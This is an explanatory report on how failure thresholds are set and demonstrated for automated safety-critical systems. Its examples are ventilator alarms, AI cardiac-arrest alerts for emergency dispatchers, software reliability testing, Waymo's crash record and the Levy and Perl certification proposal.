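Suppose the limit is one serious injury in 100,000 patient-days, and every uncorrected failure causes a serious injury. The alarm works in 99 per cent of failures, and staff who arrive in time correct the problem in 95 per cent of cases. The table varies only how often they arrive in time.

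| Staff arrive in time | Failures they correct | Permitted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 1 in 100,000 patient-days |
| 60% | 56% | 1 in 44,000 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 99% | 93% | 1 in 6,900 |

Even an excellent staff response justifies a threshold only about 15 times looser. If staff often arrive late, the threshold can be only slightly more than twice as loose.

Hospitals have good reason to doubt that staff will always respond quickly. Nurses hear so many alarms that they may become slower to respond or turn some of them off, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms from intensive care patients and found that 89 per cent were false. A nurse can reasonably expect the next alarm to be false, but that expectation may delay the response to a real emergency.

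The time staff have to respond to a failure also varies. Suppose a ventilator stops and the patient cannot breathe at all. If the lungs hold 2 litres of gas, half of it oxygen, and the body uses a quarter of a litre of oxygen a minute, the supply lasts four minutes at most. The patient is in danger before then, and a nurse may be helping someone else. If the ventilator instead supplies slightly too much oxygen, staff may have hours to notice.

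Automation can also hide the signs clinicians rely on. As a patient's lungs get worse, an automatic ventilator might raise the oxygen it delivers from 40 to 90 per cent, keeping the blood oxygen reading normal. The low blood oxygen alarm would not sound until the ventilator could add almost no more oxygen. The FDA warns of such unnoticed decline and recommends telling staff when the device approaches its limits.

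People may also watch less carefully when a machine is usually right. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a trial with 24 patients, staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with automation and 17 without it. This saves work but gives staff fewer reasons to examine the settings.

Critical Care Reviews notes that clinicians usually adjust oxygen intermittently, so a patient under manual care can remain below the prescribed range between checks. An automatic device may therefore be safer overall even if staff sometimes miss its failures. The device should be compared with manual care as it is actually practiced, but the gaps in manual care do not show that staff will catch the device's mistakes.

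The FDA asks manufacturers to verify that users can carry out the response a fallback depends on. It also recommends that clinical studies record what people do when a device develops a fault. Such findings are better evidence than assuming that a competent nurse will respond correctly, especially if the tests include several patients, a busy shift and other alarms.

A somewhat looser threshold is reasonable for slow errors that a separate sensor can detect and that staff have shown they can correct. For a sudden loss of breathing support, an independent backup that starts automatically is much safer than a faster alarm. An insulin system used at home has to protect its user with even less help, because the only person who can respond may be asleep.

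## Emergency calls: AI that helps dispatchers

An emergency dispatcher usually has only the caller's voice to go on, whereas a nurse who doubts a ventilator can look at the patient. Health services therefore expect dispatchers to miss some emergencies, and they set targets far looser than the limits for aircraft. Since 2019, AI that analyses calls has detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers have, but in a randomised trial its alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' performance.

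### From the call to the ambulance

Countries handle emergency calls differently. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that in Copenhagen, the police answer first and spend about 15 seconds handing a medical call to a nurse or paramedic. The dispatcher finds out where the patient is and what is wrong, sets a priority and arranges an ambulance, then may coach the caller until it arrives. Many centres use a protocol, a script of questions based on symptoms. According to *DispatchMAS*, vague descriptions, language differences, distressed callers and the mental load on the dispatcher make this difficult even with a script.

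AI can enter at each step.

| Step | What AI can do | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| The caller describes the problem | Transcribe or translate the call | Drops the "not" from "not breathing" |
| The dispatcher checks for cardiac arrest | Raise an alert | Misses an arrest, or raises so many false alerts that dispatchers ignore them |
| The dispatcher ranks the urgency | Suggest a priority, or a nurse instead of an ambulance | Ranks a heart attack as minor |
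| The dispatcher chooses a unit | Predict which suitable ambulance will arrive first | Picks a slower one |

An error in a call's transcript can cause later errors, because some programs rank urgency from the transcript. Some of this software has no learned component. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) classifies a program that always sends the nearest free ambulance as automation, not AI.

### Thresholds for human dispatchers

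In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping and the patient loses consciousness. Chest compressions, the main part of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), keep some blood moving until a defibrillator arrives. The American Heart Association's *AHA Telecommunicator CPR (T-CPR) Advisory* tells dispatchers to ask whether the patient is conscious and whether they are breathing normally. If both answers are no, the dispatcher should send an ambulance and start CPR instructions. These two questions could identify 92 per cent of arrests in which the dispatcher gets both answers.

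The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* sets targets for dispatch centres. In *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*, Byrsell, Claesson and colleagues (2021) compared recordings of 936 Swedish calls from 2018 with those targets.

| Measure | Target | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all arrests recognised | 75% | 79% |
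| Share of recognisable arrests recognised | 95% | 85% |
| Share of recognised arrests with compressions on the dispatcher's instructions | 75% | 61% |
| Median time to recognition | Under 90 seconds | 113 seconds |
| Median time to first instructed compression | Under 150 seconds | 240 seconds |

A call does not count as "recognisable" if, for example, the caller hangs up or is not with the patient. A centre could improve its score on the second measure by excluding every difficult call, but those calls would still count in the first measure.

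Trauma care also has limits for both missed cases and false alarms. Under-triage is the share of seriously injured patients who do not get the higher level of care they need, such as treatment at a hospital with a trauma team. Over-triage is unnecessary use of that care. In its guidance, the American College of Surgeons accepts about 5 per cent under-triage and about 25 to 35 per cent over-triage.

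Researchers calculate over-triage in two ways, which give very different results. Suppose 500 of 10,000 injured people are seriously hurt, and ambulance crews take 475 of them to a trauma centre, so under-triage is 5 per cent. If an over-triage rate of 35 per cent means the share of patients taken there who did not need it, the centre receives about 256 people unnecessarily. If it means the share of people not seriously hurt who were taken there, the centre receives 3,325 unnecessarily.

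#### Why missing one in twenty is tolerated

A miss rate of one in twenty is a 5 per cent probability of failure on demand, which no regulator would accept for a system that keeps an airliner in the air. In triage, some serious cases show no clear signs when someone has to decide. A patient the crew misjudges still reaches a hospital, where doctors can find the injury and transfer them. Catching the last few cases would also mean sending many more people to trauma centres, where they would occupy surgeons other patients need.

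An ambulance crew is much less likely to be able to correct a dispatcher's mistake in a cardiac arrest, because the patient may die first. The targets allow dispatchers to miss one in twenty recognisable arrests and one in four of all arrests. These figures reflect what a good centre can achieve by telephone and don't mean that the missed arrests are acceptable in themselves.

It is also unclear how many lives the targets save. Byrsell and colleagues estimated that 73 more people would have survived if every eligible patient in their sample had received compressions within 90 seconds. Only 66 people in the whole sample survived, and the estimate depends on about 30 patients who received compressions that quickly, about six of whom survived. *Evaluation of telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation recommendations for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2022) found little or no measurable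 link between meeting the targets and survival. The evidence for early CPR itself is stronger, so the doubt is mainly about whether these cut-offs are right.

### The Copenhagen studies

The Copenhagen software used a neural network to convert speech to text, and a classifier then estimated from the text the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. The software updated this estimate every second and raised an alert when the probability passed a set level. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, it gave dispatchers no explanation.

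In 2019 the Copenhagen researchers published a comparison of the model and dispatchers on 108,607 recorded calls. The model detected 84.1 per cent of cardiac arrests (its sensitivity), against 72.5 per cent for dispatchers. It correctly left 97.3 per cent of other calls unflagged (its specificity), against 98.8 per cent for dispatchers. The model's median time to recognition was 44 seconds, ten seconds faster than the dispatchers'.

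How impressive this is depends on how well dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests without the model. Byrsell and colleagues cite dispatcher recognition rates of 71 per cent in Copenhagen, 83 per cent in Stockholm and 96 per cent in Oslo. The model would have improved on Copenhagen's rate, but Oslo's dispatchers might have done better without it, if the three cities counted arrests in the same way.

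Blomberg and colleagues' 2021 trial tested whether the alerts helped. From September 2018 to December 2019, the model analyzed live calls. Whenever it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly showed or suppressed the alert. The analysis covered 654 calls in which the model was correct.

| Result | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
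| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant.

#### How a more sensitive model can fail to help

Dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the model flagged. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, roughly the gap between the model and dispatchers in the earlier study. But even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 points. The observed gain of 2.6 points has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the trial can't exclude a modest benefit.

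The dispatchers often failed to act on correct alerts. They missed 22 cardiac arrests with a correct alert on the screen. In the other calls, they typically recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert, the same delay as when the computer had hidden the alert.

The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts, since 82 per cent of those they saw were false, and alarm fatigue can affect dispatchers as well as nurses. The alerts also came without an explanation, which would have made it harder to tell the true ones from the false ones. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more, and that the model needed better specificity.

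The model was also often unavailable, processing only 75 per cent of calls because its servers were too small. An 85 per cent sensitivity on those calls amounts to detecting about 64 per cent of all arrests, which is lower than the dispatchers' own rate. A threshold for such a tool has to account for the time when it is switched off or broken.

### Sensitivity and false alarms in 100,000 calls

Suppose a centre receives 100,000 calls, 1,000 (1 per cent) of them for cardiac arrests. The first two rows below use the live Copenhagen rates. Dispatchers had a sensitivity of 77.5 per cent and a specificity of 99.6 per cent, while the model had 85.0 and 97.4 per cent. The third row is an invented setting that triggers more easily, with 95 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity.

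| Who or what decides | Arrests found | Arrests missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | 775 | 225 | 396 | 34% |
| Model | 850 | 150 | 2,574 | 75% |
| Model, more sensitive setting | 950 | 50 | 9,900 | 91% |

The model's specificity is only 2.2 percentage points below the dispatchers', but that difference applies to 99,000 calls. Using the model instead of the dispatchers adds 29 false alarms for each extra cardiac arrest found. The more sensitive setting adds 73 false alarms for each further arrest found, and one call in ten then produces a false alarm.

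The last column shows one measure of over-triage, by which only the dispatchers are within the trauma range of 25 to 35 per cent. The other measure is the share of calls without an arrest that cause an alarm. All three are at 10 per cent or less on that measure and would pass easily. A supplier could therefore describe the same model as far outside the accepted range or comfortably within it.

False alarms for cardiac arrest do little direct harm. The American Heart Association estimates that fewer than 11 per cent of people wrongly thought to be in arrest receive CPR, and that compressions injure about 1 in 50 adults who do not need them. The injuries were all to the chest wall. If dispatchers acted on every alert at the model's normal setting, its 2,574 false alarms would cause at most six such injuries.

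Extra ambulance responses are the larger burden. In Copenhagen, about 35 per cent of false alerts were for calls that had not already received the full cardiac arrest response. At that rate, the example centre would send about 900 extra urgent responses. The American Heart Association reports that patients whose callers receive CPR instructions are 64 per cent more likely to survive. If all callers in 75 additional detected arrests receive instructions, and this raises survival from about 6 to 10 per cent, about three more patients would survive.

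Whether 900 responses are worth three lives depends on how busy the ambulances are. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that acting on every alert would have increased Copenhagen's urgent dispatches by only 2.7 per cent, which a well-staffed service could probably handle. If every ambulance is already out, the extra trips would delay help for other patients, some of whom might die.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

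Dispatch centres are adopting AI faster than researchers are publishing evidence about it. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 per cent of US emergency call centres are using, piloting or only evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 professionals. Respondents wanted to start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, included only three studies on recognising cardiac arrests and activating the emergency response.

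The most disputed deployment is in Seattle. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) revealed that the fire department was using AI on medical calls without the public's knowledge. The software, from the Danish company Corti, listens to every such call and prompts dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance. GeekWire reports that the live prompts began in December 2023 and that the department's medical director credited them with increasing the number of calls passed to nurses.

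This use is riskier than Copenhagen's. A false cardiac arrest alert wastes an ambulance trip, whereas a wrong prompt to divert a call can leave a seriously ill person without an ambulance. The relevant measure of safety is the share of diverted callers who urgently needed an ambulance, not the number of calls diverted. By the rule of three, the department would have to follow up 3,000 diverted callers and find none who urgently needed an ambulance to show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1 in 1,000.

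Seattle lacks some of the data for this. FireRescue1 reported that when a council member asked in September 2026 about ambulance waits after these transfers, the fire chief replied that tracking them was the responsibility of AMR, the private ambulance contractor. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, still describes the system as a pilot, more than two and a half years after the prompts began.

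EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo warned of bias related to accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the city to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. Suspension also has a drawback, because nurse lines free ambulances for people who need them more. The city could pause only the prompts to divert calls and keep any functions that don't reduce the emergency response.

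An average threshold would not reveal the bias that the memo described. If a model detected 86 per cent of arrests for most callers but only 60 per cent for the 5 per cent with an unfamiliar accent, its overall sensitivity would still be 84.7 per cent. The example centre would have only about 50 arrests a year in the smaller group, so it could measure that group's rate only to within about 14 percentage points either way. Several centres would have to combine their data to get a useful estimate.

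*TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for callers with Caribbean accents, tries to make transcription failures safer. When the transcript is uncertain and the caller sounds distressed, the system would move the call up the queue for a dispatcher, who still makes the triage decision. This is a sensible fallback because it doesn't need an accurate transcript, but it could fail to prioritize a caller who stays calm in an emergency if the software also mishears the words.

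### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priority, or triages emergency patients. The Act exempts some tools that perform only a narrow procedural task from its high-risk duties, so simple transcription might be exempt. A tool that alerts dispatchers to a cardiac arrest or prompts them to divert a call would be much harder to exempt.

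The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify foreseeable risks and reduce them as far as technically feasible through design. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also use suitably representative data, make human oversight possible, state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand.

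The Act gives no number for that judgement. Levy and Perl find the same gap in the main American framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention, and propose that an authority set the permitted failure probability. They also cite the legal scholar Ebers, who criticises the Act for letting providers largely certify themselves. Under the rules for medical devices, each manufacturer similarly sets its own criteria.

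Two providers could disagree about whether a sensitivity of 85 per cent is acceptable, because it is above the 77.5 per cent that Copenhagen's dispatchers achieved but below the 95 per cent that the American Heart Association expects for recognisable arrests. The Act does not specify which comparison is right, or how many false alarms an ambulance service should tolerate in return for higher sensitivity.

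The Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, amended the Act to postpone providers' duties for listed uses, including emergency calls, to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

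## Showing that a learned system meets its threshold

If an authority sets the numerical threshold missing from the EU AI Act, the provider still has to show that its system meets it. Two papers from 1993 explain why this is so difficult for any software when the permitted failure rate is very low. Both are about conventional programs, but most of their reasoning also applies to learned components.

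### The limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, or about once in 10 billion hours. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They add that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

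Software that seldom makes decisions is an exception. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test lasts 1.14 million years for a program that makes ten decisions a second, but about 16 months for one that makes a single decision a day. An AI that gives advice a few times a day could therefore be much easier to test than one that steers. But the tester would need about 400 million realistic cases and a way to check each answer.

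Finding and correcting errors improves a system's reliability more and more slowly, because the common errors appear first and the rest take longer to find. In a military-style command and control program described in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault.

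Faster computers have since made long simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but point out that confidence in the results then depends on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct. They also deny having set a universal limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though some later writers had assumed they did. What a developer can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect.

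### What earlier evidence adds

Engineers usually have some opinion of a program before they test it. Bayesian statistics combines that opinion with the test result. For a test without failures, the rule is

chance after the test ∝ chance before the test × exp(−failure rate × hours tested)

Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a program fails once in a billion hours, as required, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that a fault makes it fail more often. They run it for 100,000 hours without a failure. The table shows what they should believe afterwards, depending on how often the suspected fault would cause a failure.

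| Failure rate with the suspected fault | Chance of the fault after the test | Average failure rate, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 0.0005% | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 3.9% | 390 times |
| 1 in a million hours | 9.1% | 92 times |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 9.9% | 11 times |

The test makes the most frequent fault very unlikely but provides almost no evidence about the rarest. The fault that leaves the most risk is the one that would cause about one failure in a test of that length.

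Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with a continuous range of possible failure rates. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To conclude after the same test that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours, an observer with one plausible form of prior belief must already have put that chance at 46 per cent, so the test adds only four percentage points.

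Most of the confidence therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the record of the development method. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 products have met their targets, the next still has a 1 in 22 chance of missing its target. Littlewood and Strigini consider this estimate optimistic because it assumes the projects are all alike. EASA's learning assurance is too new to provide even this much evidence.

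By 2011 they had come to see careful development mainly as evidence that a program has no faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. This makes sense for a short program that engineers can check completely, but it helps little with a network that has already made errors in testing, because that network is known to be imperfect.

### Independent versions that fail together

Developers can also write several versions of a program and let them vote. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions each give a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two are wrong together. With independent failures, the chance is

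3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² per run

That is about 1 failure in 93 million hours at one run a second. In the next table, each version's error rate stays the same and only the overlap between errors changes.

| How the errors overlap | System failures per run | System failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All errors fall in the same hardest 1% of inputs, but are independent there | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
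| Each pair of versions shares 1 error in 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All three versions make the same errors | 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |

The second row shows why using separate teams is not enough. Each version is wrong on 1 in 10,000 hard inputs, and the teams never copy each other's mistakes, yet the system fails 100 times more often than the simple calculation predicts. For neural networks, the hard inputs might be photographs taken facing a low sun.

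Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can reveal joint failures only when they are fairly common. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and two failed together once in 10 million, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

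In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using multiple versions still gives some gain over a single version. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood avoid estimating how much the versions' failures overlap by pairing a very reliable channel with a second one that may be perfect, usually because it is much simpler. If the first channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the second contains any fault, the pair fails on no more than about 1 demand in a million.

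A learned component could be the first channel and a conventional monitor the second, provided that a perfect monitor would catch every dangerous output.

### Driverless cars

No other learned system that can kill people has as much public evidence behind it as the driverless car. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. With no deaths and 95 per cent confidence, the distance is

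−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Measuring the rate of less serious outcomes takes far less driving because they happen more often. The first three rates below are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the cities where its robotaxis operate.

| Outcome or limit | Rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
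|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag opens | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death, US average | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, at 30 miles an hour | 0.000033 | 90 billion |

Showing that a system meets the aviation limit takes more than 300 times as much evidence as showing that it meets the human death rate, and about 100,000 times as much as for the injury rate. A human baseline is easier to test against because people crash fairly often.

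#### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes its crash counts alongside the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are inferred from its published percentages, and the 95 per cent intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human crash rate is exact.

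| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault and injuries to people outside its cars. Injury crashes with pedestrians were down by 93 per cent and those with cyclists by 86 per cent. The smallest reduction was 48 per cent, for rear-end crashes.

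Waymo builds the human baseline from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward to account for the injury crashes, about 32 per cent, that police never hear of. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

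Crash rates can be compared only if they use the same unit. Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes, and an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would nearly double its fleet's apparent risk relative to human drivers.

The estimated reduction in Waymo's injury crashes relative to human drivers has stayed near 80 per cent as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites 80 per cent over the first 7.1 million miles, and Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) cites 79 per cent over 56.7 million. Waymo's own researchers produced those figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has since made its own comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars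 crash less often than people* reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. For all police-reportable crashes the reduction was 68 per cent, ranging from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, on a small sample.

A difference this large would be hard to explain away. The main criticisms concern how widely the result applies. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available, and according to Claims Journal, IIHS considers the national data too poor to monitor a large expansion. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that a group representing insurers still wants data on the cost and causes of claims. The five areas also have little snow, so the record doesn't show how Waymo's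 vehicles would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

Waymo combines all its software versions in these totals. Suppose its newest version has driven 5 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 19 injury crashes over that distance, so a large decline in safety would soon show. They would have had only one crash with a serious injury or death, so having none would be weak evidence that the version is safe. Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough by testing it against internal criteria before release, not by using these totals.

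#### Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure

Waymo's total mileage is now almost exactly the RAND distance, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other cars. Waymo was not to blame, but the national death rate includes such crashes. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million.

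At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so one death more or less changes the result. The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and reports them together with serious injuries.

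A small improvement is even harder to prove. If driverless cars killed 20 per cent fewer people per mile than human drivers, researchers would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the cars were safer.

The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since the same kinds of crash cause both. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the crashes people have, but they can't show new kinds of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

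#### The careful and competent driver

Some laws set a higher standard than the average driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's reduction compared with them would be about 64 per cent instead of 82.

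Nobody knows the real figure for careful drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive. Waymo cites a partial substitute, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90 per cent fewer than those built from 2018 to 2021. The second comparison removes some of the advantage of a modern car, but it still includes bad drivers.

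A regulator can also define the competent driver by how that driver would react. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to notice a car cutting in, starts to brake 0.75 seconds later and brakes hard. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before the brakes come on. The automated system must avoid the collisions this driver would avoid. Engineers can test that in simulation without waiting for accidents, but only for situations they have thought of.

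The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also include a suggested limit of 1 death in 10 million hours of operation. At 30 miles an hour, that is about a third of the US death rate in the RAND calculation, and demonstrating it would take about 900 million miles without a death.

### The Levy and Perl proposal

Waymo's evidence comes from cars already on the road. In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a way to assess a system before it enters service. A public authority first sets the highest permitted failure probability and the range of inputs for which it must hold. The developer then uses a statistical test to put an upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system passes if the bound is within the limit.

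The best part of Levy and Perl's proposal is that it separates choosing a risk threshold from testing whether a system meets it. They compare choosing the threshold to setting a speed limit, which accepts some deaths in return for mobility, and argue that this choice belongs to the public and its representatives rather than to engineers. The separation would also stop a developer from choosing a threshold after seeing the results, and anyone could repeat the test to check a certificate.

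#### How the test works

The first stage of the test, called RoMA, measures how easily small changes to one input cause a wrong answer. The input might be a photograph in which the network correctly recognises a pedestrian.

1. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the photograph, within the permitted range.
2. It runs each copy through the network and records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer.
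3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a standard formula and checks again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to win.

Suppose the wrong scores from 1,000 copies average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a wrong answer wins at 0.50. That is six standard deviations above the average:

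(0.50 − 0.20) / 0.05 = 6

On a normal curve, a value this high occurs about once in a billion draws. The highest score among the 1,000 copies would typically be only about 0.36, so the program has estimated the chance of a score far higher than any in its sample.

The second stage, gRoMA, repeats this for many randomly chosen photographs of pedestrians and averages the results. It then adds a margin, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, to allow for the photographs outside the sample. EASA also suggests this inequality for the generalisation gap.

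#### The automatic braking example

Levy and Perl apply the scheme to a car's automatic emergency brake, using the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide this limit among three kinds of interference, weighting each by how often it occurs. The figures in this example are invented.

| Interference | Share of driving time | Permitted failures per hour while it lasts | Part of the limit used |
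|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | | | 10⁻⁹ |

Levy and Perl use the example to explain the procedure, but they report no photographs, sample size or measured failure rate. They call it a structured proof of concept and say that testing a real system is an immediate priority. The example is therefore not evidence that any emergency brake meets the limit.

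They note that a developer can calculate the sample size for this limit in advance, but they do not give it. With 99 per cent confidence, the margin falls to one in a billion only when

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs

At a million photographs a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Simply counting errors would require 4.6 billion independent photographs without an error, which is 500 million times fewer but still impractical. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's margin is very cautious and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

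The units don't match either. The test gives a probability per altered photograph, while the limit is per hour, and converting one to the other is as hard as it was for the landing aid.

#### Are small changes like real driving?

Most of the variety on a road comes from new scenes, such as a person carrying a mattress or lying in the road, which slight changes to a photograph of someone walking can't reproduce. Glare, scratches and noise also affect real cameras, and a network that fails when they alter an image slightly is unfit for use.

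The test also alters only photographs that the network already recognises correctly, so a network that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in perfect conditions could still pass. The authority would need to add that error rate to the test result.

Levy and Perl state that the certificate does not cover inputs outside the chosen range or gradual changes in the surroundings. They propose a monitor that recognises such inputs and brings the car to a safe state, though this is hard with camera images.

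#### Do rare errors follow the curve?

Scores can fit a normal curve in the middle of their range but not at the extremes. Suppose 1 altered copy in 100,000 has glare exactly over the pedestrian's head, and the network always fails on such copies. A sample of 1,000 copies would contain none of them 99 per cent of the time, and the scores would still pass the check for a normal curve. The true failure probability would be 10,000 times the estimate. Even if the normal curve is right, a standard deviation of 0.055 instead of 0.05 raises the estimate about 25-fold.

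In reply to such doubts, Levy and Perl cite comparisons with exact counts. On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA came within 1 per cent of the true probability in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test on language models, it estimated 94.44 per cent when the true figure was 94.61 per cent. These are good results for common errors. But a gap of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times one in a billion, so they don't support the method at the aviation limit.

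If the scores fail the check, the developer can count every case, which is possible only for small problems, or narrow the range of inputs until the scores pass. Narrowing the range is honest if the certificate lists the excluded cases, but those may be the dangerous ones. Levy and Perl also concede that random sampling can miss a narrow, catastrophic weakness, and that an unsafe system can be certified as a result.

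The method looks more useful for looser limits, such as one error in 1,000. Even there, Hoeffding's margin would require at least 2.3 million photographs, while a simple count would need only 4,600, provided the system made no errors on them. An authority could keep the first half of the proposal and replace the second half with counting, which needs no assumption about the shape of the curve.

#### After an update

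Retraining the network invalidates the measured bound, but not the limit, the range of inputs or the test procedure. Levy and Perl therefore require a new test after every material update. Because the test needs only the network's outputs, an outside body could run it without seeing the weights. Repeating the test is also faster than collecting road mileage again, which takes months.

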